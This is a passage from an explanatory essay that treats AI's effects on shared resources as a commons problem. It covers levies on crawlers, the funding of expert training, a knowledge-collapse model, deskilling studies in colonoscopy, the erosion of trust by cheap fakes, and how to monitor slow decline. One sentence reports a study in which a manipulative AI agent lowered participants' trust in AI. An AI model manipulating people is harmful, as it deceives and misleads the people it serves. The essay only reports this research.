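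Payment can also be based on the number of pages copied. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, announced a system called pay per crawl, which lets a site quote a price when a crawler requests a page. But a crawler may copy a page only once, so at one cent a page, the AI company pays one cent whether its model uses the page in a million answers or none. Charging per page works better for live search, where an AI system fetches the page again for each question and so pays roughly in line with its use.

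Payment could instead depend on commercial benefit. *Mining the commons*, an essay on Wikipedia, proposes a "commons levy" on high-volume AI use. The money would support contributors, community governance and the smaller language editions, and no single company could supply more than a fixed share of Wikimedia's budget. The essay argues that the levy would not itself be enclosure as long as its terms are public and the community oversees them. That condition seems right. A levy that left reading free would take nothing from ordinary users, and the cap would limit a large payer's power to dictate terms. But it would be hard to work out how much of a model's revenue depends on Wikipedia, and a company could avoid the levy by hiding its crawler.

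The money a levy raises also has to lead to new knowledge. Servers and software cost money, but volunteers wrote most of the text on Wikipedia and Stack Overflow. The research that Wachs and colleagues review suggests that monetary rewards tend to crowd out people's motives for volunteering, while recognition can strengthen them. A levy would probably do more good by paying for tools, translation support and legal protection than by paying for each article.

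Contributions in kind avoid some of these problems. Kim and colleagues suggest that an AI system without a reliable answer could direct its user to a human community. If the user agreed to post the question there, the community would gain new questions, which Stack Overflow has been losing. The operator could also send back corrections and links to the sources it used. Such help would count as proportional only if it grew with use, and companies have little reason to offer it while their rivals do not.

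Törbel's wintering rule, which tied the size of each herd to its owner's supply of hay, offers a model for editors who use AI themselves. Korean Wikipedia's daily limit applies to every WikiVault user, regardless of how much they review. A rule closer to Törbel's would let editors publish one machine translation for each one they had reviewed, so that the heaviest users would also review the most.

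## Human expertise and who pays to renew it

An editor can check a machine translation only if she knows both languages well, which takes years. Programmers, surgeons and accountants also need years of training, and a firm that trains them may lose them to a rival.

Suppose a trainee costs a firm 90 in wages and supervision and does junior work worth 70, for a net cost of 20. Once trained, she will be worth 100 more to her employer than she is paid, but there is an even chance that she will leave for another employer as soon as she is trained. The firm therefore expects to gain 50 for a net cost of 20, so it trains her. Then an AI system becomes able to do the same junior work for 10. The trainee's work now saves the firm only 10, so her net cost rises to 80 and the firm expects to lose 30 by training her. Employers as a group would still gain 20. Whenever the net cost is between 50 and 100,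 the firm's interest conflicts with the group's in this way, as each herder's does on Hardin's pasture.

The economist Gary Becker pointed out in the 1960s that trainees can pay for portable skills themselves by accepting low wages while they learn. That helps when the gap is small, but in the example the net cost has risen by 60. Few beginners could live on wages that much lower, or would want to borrow to train for a career that AI might cut short.

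Junior work is also how people learn. A trainee lawyer who reads hundreds of dull contracts learns what a normal one looks like. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe a 2025 model by the economist Ide in which automating entry-level tasks can slow long-term growth, because novices pick up unwritten knowledge by working beside experts. An AI tutor might replace some of that learning, but a firm that has stopped hiring beginners has little reason to provide one.

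### How slowly the stock falls

The stock-and-flow equation used for an archive of answers also works for experts. Suppose that a field has 100 experts, that 3 per cent of them retire each year and that three new ones normally replace them. If entry falls by half, the number after *t* years is

50 + 50 × 0.97^*t*.

About 87 per cent of the experts remain after ten years and 77 per cent after twenty, although entry halved in the first year. If it takes eight years to become an expert, a hiring cut has no effect on the stock until the ninth year, and 97 per cent remain after ten. (Treating retirement as a constant share flatters the later figures. Retirees mostly come from the large older cohorts, so once fewer experts enter, the loss would be closer to 1.5 experts every year.)

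Having fewer experts is a problem only if the field still needs as many as before. If AI halves both the number of experts and the need for them, the field ends up with the right number. Employers who stop hiring beginners are in effect assuming that the need will fall, but if they were wrong, much of the harm would fall on other people.

### Fewer people starting out

The best current figures on entry-level jobs in the United States come from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at the same set of firms until June 2026. From November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower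 than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Firms opened this gap mostly by hiring fewer young people, and less through departures. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to replace tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to support their own work. We would expect this pattern if AI were removing junior work, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation. The gap shrinks when they adjust for how much education each occupation requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller difference.

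If entry fell by 19 per cent and stayed at that lower level, there would be about 95 per cent as many experts after ten years and 91 per cent as many after twenty. This decline is much milder than in the first example, though the shortfall would still be growing.

Entry can also fall because students who think AI will soon do a profession's work choose another subject, even where employers still want beginners. That choice may be sensible for them and for the economy, but it is hard to reverse if the profession needs them a decade later. Payroll data would show their absence as reduced hiring, so the figures cannot separate students' decisions from employers'. People may also quit after doing most of their training, and the field then loses the years and money spent teaching them.

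### Whether experts lose their skill

People who stay in their jobs can also get worse at them. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in late 2021. The AI ran on some days and was off on others. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after.

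The later group contained more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so that difference cannot explain the fall. The decline remained clear after adjusting for age and sex. But the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, treats the result as a signal that needs further testing, because a comparison of two periods can also reflect other changes between them.

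A Norwegian trial points the other way. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The less experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 per cent of patients before AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent after its removal. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the rate after removal was no better than the rate before AI. The experienced doctors' rates hardly changed. Of the 13 doctors, six got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

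The two studies are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may be a lapse in attention that ends when doctors stop using AI. Some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors also did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, too few to reveal a small change. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that more research is needed to confirm deskilling.

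Neither study covers people who learn with AI from their first day. The least experienced Norwegians had already done at least 100 colonoscopies. AI helped them find more polyps, but there is no clear sign that they learned to find more without it. Practice may restore a doctor's lapsed skill, but only if the doctor acquired that skill in the first place.

### The knowledge-collapse model

Acemoglu and colleagues offer a theory of how such individual choices could wear down what a whole community knows. In each period of their model, a new generation makes decisions that require two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is common to everyone, while context-specific knowledge, such as a particular patient's symptoms, concerns one case. They assume that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge.

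People learn by making an effort. A doctor who puzzles over a difficult case learns about the patient and also adds slightly to general medical knowledge. The patient's recovery rewards the effort, but the doctor's contribution to medicine is too small to affect her decisions. When AI supplies good advice about the patient, she rationally makes less effort and so contributes less to general knowledge.

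General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. Let *X* be the precision of what the community knows, *C* what one generation adds and *v* the uncertainty that change introduces. The next generation starts with

*X*′ = 1 / (1/(*X* + *C*) + *v*).

If *X* and *C* are both 1 and *v* is 0.5, the stock stays at 1. If *C* halves and stays at 0.5, the stock settles at about 0.78. But *C* may fall further, because effort yields less when general knowledge is poorer, and lower effort would reduce the stock again.

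Whether this loop ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1 per cent. The critical value is 4. When the stock is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to *X*², while the reward for effort is proportional to the square root of *X*. If the stock drops to a quarter of a small initial level, maintaining it takes a sixteenth of the effort, and the reward halves. With an elasticity of 2, people still make a quarter of their former effort, which is more than maintenance requires, so the stock grows. With an elasticity of 6, they make only a sixty-fourth, and the stock keeps shrinking towards zero.

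Acemoglu and colleagues find that better AI advice lowers general knowledge but does not destroy it when the elasticity is below 4. Above 4, a community that starts with enough knowledge can keep it if the AI stays below a certain accuracy, but beyond that level every community ends up with none. They also find that moderately accurate advice raises long-run welfare, very accurate advice lowers it, and better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

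For the elasticity to exceed 4, a 10 per cent cut in the reward would have to reduce effort by more than a third, which is a strong response. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that nobody has measured this elasticity, on which the collapse depends, and that it surely differs between fields. Doctors, lawyers and engineers keep learning partly because of licences, liability and reputation. The evidence of harm also comes from particular settings, such as Stack Overflow, where users now ask fewer questions.

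They are most critical of the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has added a great deal, and AI now produces new mathematics. AI can also help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, so that each hour of effort contributes more. Acemoglu and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in an extension of their model where AI generates knowledge without human effort. The low-knowledge outcome then retains some knowledge instead of none. But if AI's contribution is large enough, the stock of knowledge could rise even while people learn less.

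Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, raises a different problem with the model. Its generations never overlap, so nobody grows old and teaches the young. This matters for a skilled workforce, where experts stay for decades and pass on much of what they know in person. Overlap would slow any collapse, though AI could weaken this teaching too if experts no longer have juniors working beside them.

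The prediction of total collapse is therefore weakly supported. The milder prediction, that people will contribute less to shared knowledge where only immediate need makes them learn, is more plausible. The two predictions lead to different remedies. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, says the analysis calls for a temporary moratorium on agentic AI followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi reply that no developer has a reason to make its product worse, and they would rather strengthen the universities, professional bodies and open archives that pool human knowledge.

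### What people would still need to know

Perhaps expertise that AI can supply does not need preserving. Few people regret that engineers forgot how to use slide rules. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. If the AI is always available, patients may be better off even if their doctors have become worse at working without it.

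This is right about much routine skill. But somebody still has to decide what the AI should aim for and judge whether it has succeeded, and Kallel and El Louadi argue that AI is least able to replace these two abilities. A council that asks for a flood wall has to decide how much risk to accept and which land to protect. AI can explain the options, but a council that understands nothing about floods will not notice if the design solves a different problem from the one the council had in mind.

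Checking AI work requires less expertise in some fields than in others. A computer can verify a mathematical proof, though a person must still confirm that it proves the intended theorem. Tests catch many software faults. A diagnosis is harder to check when its consequences appear years later. A nominal human check may also add nothing, or make the result worse. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy, and another in which GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent on diagnostic cases while doctors with access to it scored 76 per cent.

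A field that delegates work to AI may need fewer experts, but those who remain need more than a course in using AI. They have to recognise plausible wrong answers, and people have mostly learned to do that by working on cases themselves. If a hospital needs only 20 of its 100 specialists, it still has to replace those 20 as they retire. Training each one also becomes more expensive for the hospital, because useful work by juniors no longer covers most of the cost.

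### Levies and training duties

An apprenticeship levy and a professional training duty are both provision rules, because they determine who maintains the stock of experts. A levy collects money from employers and pays it to those that train new experts. In the earlier example, the firm would need a grant of just over 30 for each trainee. A field with 100 experts that needs three new ones a year would have to raise about 90 a year, or 0.9 for each expert employed.

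The basis of the levy matters more as firms delegate work to AI. Britain's apprenticeship levy, introduced in 2017, took 0.5 per cent of an employer's annual pay bill above £3 million. Under such a levy, a firm that replaces a fifth of its staff with AI pays less, even if it has stopped training and depends on other firms for the experts who check the AI's work. A charge for each expert employed tracks a firm's use of expertise more closely but gives firms another reason to employ fewer experts. A charge on revenue avoids both problems but also bills some firms that hardly use the expertise.

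The British levy could pay for training and assessment but not for apprentices' wages. Wages are the part of the cost that AI increases most, because the firm is paying someone whose work it no longer needs. A grant for supervised practice would address the problem more directly.

A training duty requires practices to provide training places instead of money. A professional body might require every practice to take on three trainees a year for each hundred experts it employs, enough to replace the retirements in the earlier example. This resembles Törbel's wintering rule because a practice's right to use the shared resource depends on what it contributes. A practice could avoid the duty by employing two experts and a great deal of AI, so the body could instead base the duty on how much work the practice signs off, whether people or AI did it.

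Duties suit medicine and law, where a licensing body already controls entry and can punish practices that ignore it. Acemoglu and colleagues note that minimum years of medical training make effort less elastic, which in their model makes collapse less likely. The licensing body could also require qualified members to do some work without AI, though the colonoscopy studies are too inconclusive to establish how much. Software has no such body, so a levy would be easier to introduce there. A levy would also be easier than a duty for small firms that cannot supervise anyone.

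A duty to take on trainees is easy to monitor by counting them, but a practice can meet it without giving them worthwhile work. A levy has a similar weakness, because employers can spend the money on courses for established staff. Neither will attract students who expect no work at the end of their training. Requiring practices to offer trainees several years of employment after they qualify would give students a better reason to start.

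## Trust as a shared resource that can run down

A firm that still hires beginners has to decide which of their applications to trust. Trust takes at least three forms. Trust in a particular person, such as a colleague of ten years, rests on what that person has done before. Generalised trust is the expectation that strangers will mostly deal honestly. Trust in an institution, such as a newspaper or a court, depends on its procedures and record, since few people know anyone who works there. Many researchers call generalised trust essential to cooperation, but they disagree about what it is, as Cohen notes in *Alternative conceptions of generalized trust (and the foundations of the social order)*.

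Trust is an attitude of people who rely on a person or organization, while trustworthiness is a quality of the person or organization itself. People can therefore trust a swindler or fail to trust an honest stranger.

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann also separated trust from confidence. Allegra Lab's *Trust a pragmatics of social life* explains that people who trust can see alternatives and take a risk, while people with confidence simply assume, for example, that their cars will not break down. When imitation is easy, people can be forced to decide whether to trust things they used to assume. Someone whose sister phoned to ask for money once had no reason to wonder whether the voice was hers, but now they may have to.

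### The acceptance threshold

The sociologist Diego Gambetta treated trust as a probability: we trust people when we think it likely enough that they will do what we need. How likely is enough depends on the stakes. Suppose that a receiver gains 1 by accepting a true message, loses 4 by accepting a false one and gets nothing by ignoring it. If a share *p* of messages is true, accepting one is worth

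*p* − 4(1 − *p*)

on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. With a gain of *G* and a loss of *L*, the threshold is *L*/(*G* + *L*).

If 85 honest messages arrive with 15 fakes, accepting all of them is worth 85 − 60 = 25. Each further fake subtracts 4, so with 21 fakes the total is down to 1. One more fake lowers the honest share to 79.4 per cent (85 of 107), and the receiver does better to ignore every message. The receiver loses little by doing so, because the fakes had already cancelled nearly all the gain. But the 85 honest senders lose their audience all at once, although none of them has done anything differently.

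The forgers lose their audience too. A single forger would have a reason to stop at 21, but among many forgers, each gains from one more fake and bears only part of the loss, like Hardin's herders. AI could bring this about just by making fakes cheaper, even if they were no more convincing. Participants in *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) trusted fake news by AI and by human writers about equally.

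The threshold applies to messages that the receiver cannot tell apart. Strangers' fakes do not undermine trust in a friend's messages as long as the receiver can recognise the friend, so generalised trust is more vulnerable than trust in particular people.

The economist George Akerlof described a related failure in his 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad offer a price that suits the average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars, which lowers the average quality and then the price. Trust in messages can collapse in the same way. With 85 honest messages and 20 fakes, 81 per cent are honest and receivers still accept them. If six honest senders give up because writing no longer seems worth the trouble, the share falls to 79.8 per cent and receivers stop accepting messages, even though the number of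 fakes has not changed.

### The liar's dividend

Doubt about everyone's evidence helps people with something to hide. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can dismiss a real recording as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians benefit from calling real scandals misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned of a real scandal involving a politician and then read an invented response from that politician. When the scandal was reported in writing, politicians who called it misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. The tactic mostly failed when participants saw the scandal on video.

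A smaller German experiment seems to give a different result for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people, mostly students, real footage of an American state politician slurring a speech. Participants rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7 after a false claim that the video was a deepfake (a convincing AI-made fake), and at about 3.0 after an apology. But an apology confirms that the politician was drunk. The video experiments by Schiff and colleagues used silence as the comparison, so both results could be right. People's belief that the video was fake explained only about a sixth of the German effect, which suggests that much of the rest came from the harm that confessing did to the politician's ratings.

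Neither study found that the false claims lowered trust in the media. The claims helped the people who made them, but a single exposure did not measurably damage other people's credibility.

### Whether use depletes trust

An older argument holds that trust, unlike a stock of fish, declines when people don't use it. The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that love, benevolence and civic spirit are not in fixed supply and, according to an essay published by FEE, that they atrophy without enough use. He also thought that people could demand too much of them. Gambetta made a similar argument about trust, and Ostrom wrote that social capital, which includes trust, wears out through disuse. FAO's *Considerations about the emergence and erosion of moral norms* traces part of the reasoning to David Hume, who thought that people restrain themselves because they have learned from experience to expect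 restraint from others.

If this is right, the remedy for overfishing, which is to catch less, would do harm if applied to trust. Neighbours who relied on one another less would probably trust one another less the following year.

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "use". People can use trust by relying on others who keep their word, which builds it, or by exploiting someone's reliance, which destroys it. The comparison to a fishery, where use depletes the stock, roughly fits the second kind of use but not the first.

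Disuse also makes a collapse of trust hard to reverse. Suppose enough fakes disappear that 90 per cent of messages are true, but a receiver still believes that only 75 per cent are. The receiver accepts nothing and so never discovers the improvement. Too much trust eventually corrects itself, because the receiver loses 4 on every fake it accepts and learns from the loss. Gambetta saw that deep distrust does not correct itself this way, because it keeps people from trying the experiment that would prove them wrong.

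The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people should aim to trust the trustworthy and distrust the rest, rather than simply to trust more. The average level of trust doesn't show whether they do this. If half the messages in a marketplace are false, and receivers who used to accept all of them now accept half, they may be rejecting only the false messages or only the true ones.

### Distrust of AI text

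Most experiments on AI and trust measure how people react when told that a text involved AI. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 such experiments with more than 3,000 participants. Dibia (2026) reports in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* that disclosing AI use in these experiments lowered trust because people saw the work as less legitimate, whether or not they had already suspected AI. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites earlier research which found that recipients also tend to see AI use as a sign of low effort and insincerity.

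How much disclosing AI use lowers trust depends on the setting. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, 2026) reports a news experiment in which detailed disclosures lowered trust but one-line disclosures did not, while both led readers to check sources more often. The experiment had only 40 participants, so it could easily have missed a small effect of the one-line disclosures. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites a larger study in which an AI label had no significant effect on credibility.

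When nobody mentions AI, it can raise trust. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, gave 802 British readers 20 pence for each of four paragraphs. Readers could keep the money or send some to the paragraph's author, who would receive three times that amount and could return a share. They sent 1.56 pence more on average to authors who had used AI. The difference was 2.49 pence where AI had most changed how the author came across and 0.58 pence where it had changed little. (Whether the extra trust was misplaced depends on how much those authors would have returned.)

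Writers therefore gain by using AI without saying so and lose by admitting it, which may be why curl's reporters stopped declaring it. This private gain also means that readers can learn less about a writer from a confident paragraph. In the main study, AI raised the perceived confidence of writers who had seemed unconfident by 18.3 points out of 100, but that of already confident writers by only 2.6.

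### When honest senders pay

None of those experiments shows a loss to people who write without AI. They would lose out only if receivers discounted their messages too. Receivers could easily do this by mistake, since Dibia notes that 4,600 participants across six experiments identified AI-written self-descriptions only 50 to 52 per cent of the time.

The best evidence of such a spillover comes from Freelancer.com, where people apply for short jobs. In April 2023 the site gave some of its paying members a tool that wrote a tailored cover letter in one click. Employers could not see who had used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analysed 5.8 million applications from before and after the tool's launch. The link between how well a letter was tailored and the chance that an employer got in touch weakened by 52 per cent overall, by 70 per cent for letters written with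 the tool and by 36 per cent for letters written without it. Some applicants who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT, so part, but probably not all, of the discount on their letters was deserved.

Employers gave 22 per cent more weight to applicants' reputation scores when deciding whom to contact, but Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the shares of jobs filled and completed. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, reached a more pessimistic result when they used data from the same site to simulate a market where written applications carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often, and wages fell by 5 per cent. The real market kept some of its signals, which may explain why wages there held steady. The hiring rate could also stay the same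 while different workers get the jobs. Honest newcomers have the most to lose, because reputation scores favour established workers.

Book reviews show false suspicion more directly. Dibia examined 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers and found that 38 of the reviews, or 4.4 per cent, alleged AI authorship. Two of these accusations concerned books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. The suspected books ranked no lower on the bestseller lists than the others, but because the sample contained only bestsellers, it would have missed any book that suspicion had kept off the lists.

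*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 17,199 readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Some readers took a quiz on telling AI pictures from real ones, which most did badly, and the rest took a quiz on current affairs. The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations and lowered an index of trust in news sources by about 0.05. Even the newspaper and Germany's public broadcasters lost trust, so the effect spilled over to honest parties. But the effect was tiny, with trust in the newspaper falling by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 3, where the average was 2.9.

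The same readers then visited the newspaper 2.5 per cent more over the next three days, and after five months about a third fewer subscribers had cancelled. Campante and colleagues explain that a reliable source can lose some trust and still become more valuable if its alternatives get worse faster. About 94 per cent of the participants already subscribed, so people with no favourite newspaper might react differently. A follow-up survey in February 2026 found no remaining effect on concern about misinformation. There is much less evidence about other public bodies, such as courts and councils.

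Distrust can also spread from one AI system to others. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants trusted AI in general less after interacting with a manipulative AI agent. The researchers measured trust the second time after telling all participants what the agent had been doing, so this disclosure may have caused part of the drop.

### Labels, identity checks and liability

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act sets transparency duties for AI systems and some of their users. But people who want to deceive will leave the labels off their AI content. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) warns that readers may then put more faith in unlabelled falsehoods, because they assume a human wrote them.

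Provenance labels address the problem by marking where genuine material comes from. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or publisher attaches a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and edits, and anyone can check whether the file still matches it. The record does not show that the content is true, since a camera that signs its files can still film a staged scene.

In the threshold example, labels restore trust in the messages that carry them but can shut out honest senders who lack them. Suppose that 80 of 85 honest messages and 2 of 22 fakes carry a label. About 98 per cent of labelled messages are then true, and receivers can accept them again. Only 5 of the 25 unlabelled messages are honest, so receivers ignore all 25. The label can hurt those five senders even where trust had been healthy. With 15 fakes, receivers accepted every message. If 80 honest senders and one forger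 now adopt the label, only 5 of the 19 unlabelled messages are honest, and receivers ignore five honest people they used to accept. Those people may have old equipment or be whistleblowers who cannot safely leave a record of where a file came from.

Identity checks tie accounts to people, so a bad record follows its owner. Curl's bans failed because its accounts lacked such a tie. But a name on file endangers a dissident if the file leaks or the government asks for it. DW reports that plans for a digital ID in Britain caused controversy about government overreach. A lasting pseudonym with a reputation attached protects privacy better, though newcomers have no reputation yet. A credential could also prove that an account belongs to one real person without revealing who, which would limit mass-produced accounts but would not stop that person from lying.

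Liability reduces the receiver's loss from a false message but doesn't help the receiver tell honest senders from forgers. If a forger has to pay the receiver 3 in compensation, the receiver loses 1 instead of 4, and the threshold drops from 80 to 50 per cent. Having to pay should also deter some forgers. Unlike a public label, liability can leave senders anonymous to their readers if a trusted body holds their names and releases them only under a court order. A refundable deposit would not require names, but it would exclude people who cannot afford it.

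Someone still has to establish that a message was false. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes* describes recordings about which experts could not reach a definite conclusion, and calls deepfake detectors unreliable. In one DW fact-check, a detector put the likelihood of AI-generated or deepfake elements at 69.6 per cent. A court that fined people on such evidence would often punish the innocent, as the error-prone agency does in Ostrom's herding game.

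## Seeing slow decline

Someone has to take the same measurements year after year to find out whether trust or public knowledge as a whole is declining. Court cases don't show this, because a court judges one disputed recording at a time.

In their 2010 review, Cox and colleagues proposed dividing Ostrom's monitoring principle into watching the users and watching the resource. The first shows whether users follow the rules, and the second shows whether the rules are strict enough. A fishery can collapse even when every boat stays within its quota, if the quota is too high. Cox and colleagues cite a comparison of four American oyster fisheries in which the two that assessed their stocks appeared more sustainable.

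Irrigators in the Peruvian case can easily monitor both each other and the water supply, because they can see each other's gates and a farmer waiting his turn can see how much water is left in the channel. People who use public knowledge can't monitor it this way. When a programmer asks an AI system for help, no other user sees the question, and nobody can count the answers that were never posted publicly.

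### Shifting baselines

People who watch a resource every day can still miss a slow decline. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly suggested that each generation of his colleagues took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured later losses from there. He called this the shifting baseline syndrome. If a stock falls by 20 per cent during each of three successive careers, each generation sees a loss of a fifth, but almost half the fish are gone by the end of the third (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

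*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies that compared how people of different ages or levels of experience saw their environment. Older people had the higher baseline or noticed more decline in 55 of the studies' 77 measures of perception. Younger people did in nine, and 13 were unclear. The pattern was strongest for depleted resources such as fish (22 of 23 clear results) and weaker for climate change (24 of 31).

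The effect is not universal. *Shifting baseline syndrome in the fishing community of Barcelona* (Zelli, Legatelois and colleagues, 2025) compared fishers' memories of six species with scientific stock assessments and found no significant discrepancy. Soga and Gaston point out that researchers who looked for the effect in fisheries and failed to find it may have published less often. Every study they reviewed questioned people of different ages at a single point in time, so none followed the same people as they grew older. Some older people may remember the past as better than it was. A researcher quoted in Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge from one generation to the next* (2009) concluded that "nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring" as a baseline.

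About 80 per cent of the measures in the review came from people such as farmers and fishers, so applying the idea to knowledge or trust is a plausible guess. Someone who learned to program in 2025 never saw Stack Overflow when it was busy and may regard a quiet forum as normal. Working generations also turn over faster than human ones, because a firm can replace most of its junior staff within a few years.

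### How long a decline can hide

Suppose that an index of some shared resource starts at 100 and falls by 2 points a year, while chance moves each annual reading up or down with a standard deviation of 3 points. An analyst fits a straight line to *n* annual readings. The standard error of its slope, which measures how far chance is likely to tilt the line, is

3 / √(*n*(*n*² − 1)/12).

The trend is significant at the usual 5 per cent level if the slope is at least a certain multiple of its standard error in size. That multiple is larger when there are few readings, because the analyst also has to estimate the noise from the same readings.

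| Annual readings | True fall so far | Slope divided by standard error | Multiple needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 points | 1.49 | 4.30 |
| 5 | 8 points | 2.11 | 3.18 |
| 6 | 10 points | 2.79 | 2.78 |
| 7 | 12 points | 3.53 | 2.57 |

Detecting the decline therefore takes about six annual readings, and even then the chance of a significant result is only slightly above 50 per cent. With seven, it is about 80 per cent. Quarterly readings would help if each were no noisier than an annual one and their errors were independent. Thirteen of them, taken over three years, would be enough.

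Six annual readings span five years. A developer that releases a new AI model every three months would release twenty in that time. By the time the trend is significant, most people will have stopped using the models that started it. Anyone who changes a rule in response will wait years more to learn whether the change worked.

### The share of AI-written pages

Some measures move much faster than this index. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, an open archive of the web. They estimate that AI had written or edited about 24 per cent of pages by August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

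The trend is clear, but estimates of the level differ widely. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) analysed 490,000 English-language pages from the same archive with one of the same detectors. It found strong signs of AI authorship on about 10 per cent of pages in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). Visokay and colleagues put the share at 32.8 per cent of English-only pages a month later. The detector's misses explain only a little of the gap. In tests it catches about 72.5 per cent of fully AI-written English text, so 10 per cent flagged would mean about 14 per cent in reality, even if it never flagged human text by mistake. Much of the rest probably arises because Visokay and colleagues include pages that AI only edited.

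Detectors also flag human text by mistake. Let *q* be the share of pages that a detector flags, *s* the share of AI pages that it catches and *f* the share of human pages that it wrongly flags. The true share of AI pages is then

(*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Visokay and colleagues set their main AI-text detector to flag only 1 per cent of human text in standard tests. On real pages from before 2022, it wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of those in English and 28.5 per cent of those that mixed English with another language. If it flags 37 per cent of a batch of bilingual pages and catches 72.5 per cent of AI text, the estimated share of AI pages is 50 per cent using the error rate from the standard tests, but 19 per cent using the rate from real bilingual pages.

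That correction is possible only because almost any flag on a page from before 2022 is an error. If people have picked up habits of style from AI systems since then, detectors may wrongly flag more human text than before, but nobody can collect an equally clean set of pages from 2026 to check this. New models also make it uncertain how much AI text detectors miss. The AI text in the non-English tests dates from 2023, and Visokay and colleagues cannot tell a change in how much their detectors miss from a change in the amount of AI text without making an assumption about one of them.

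The archive's coverage may change over time, because it leaves out sites that block crawlers. If 24 of 100 pages are AI-written and the owners of 20 human-written pages block crawlers, the measured AI-written share rises from 24 to 30 per cent, although nobody has published anything new.

Even with a perfect detector, the share of pages written by AI would not show whether the web had declined. A web with 100 human pages and 32 AI pages is 24 per cent AI-written, but it may have lost no human pages, and the AI pages may be accurate. How much AI text readers see also depends on which sites they visit. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on 27.5 per cent of pages on the least-linked sites, 11.6 per cent on the most-linked and about 6 per cent on American government and university sites. The share among new pages would be a better early warning than the share among all pages, but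 Pew Research Center found a publication date on only 10 to 15 per cent of pages, and those are not a random selection.

### Questions, trust and unaided skill

Counting the questions people ask in public is quick and easy. The fall at Stack Overflow was steep enough to see without a long data series. But a question that would have taught a newcomer and later readers something counts the same as one that has already been asked a hundred times. The count also falls if software gets easier to use.

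Trust surveys detect decline more slowly. If half of 1,000 people say most strangers can be trusted, the standard error is about 1.6 points, and two surveys of that size have to differ by 4.4 points for the change to be significant. A decline of 2 points a year takes more than two years to get that large, and a change in the question's wording can make later results impossible to compare with earlier ones. Asking people whether trust has declined would bring back the shifting baseline, because each of them would compare the present with a different past. People's answers can also differ from their behaviour. The German newspaper readers who took the quiz on AI pictures reported slightly less trust in the paper and then visited it more.

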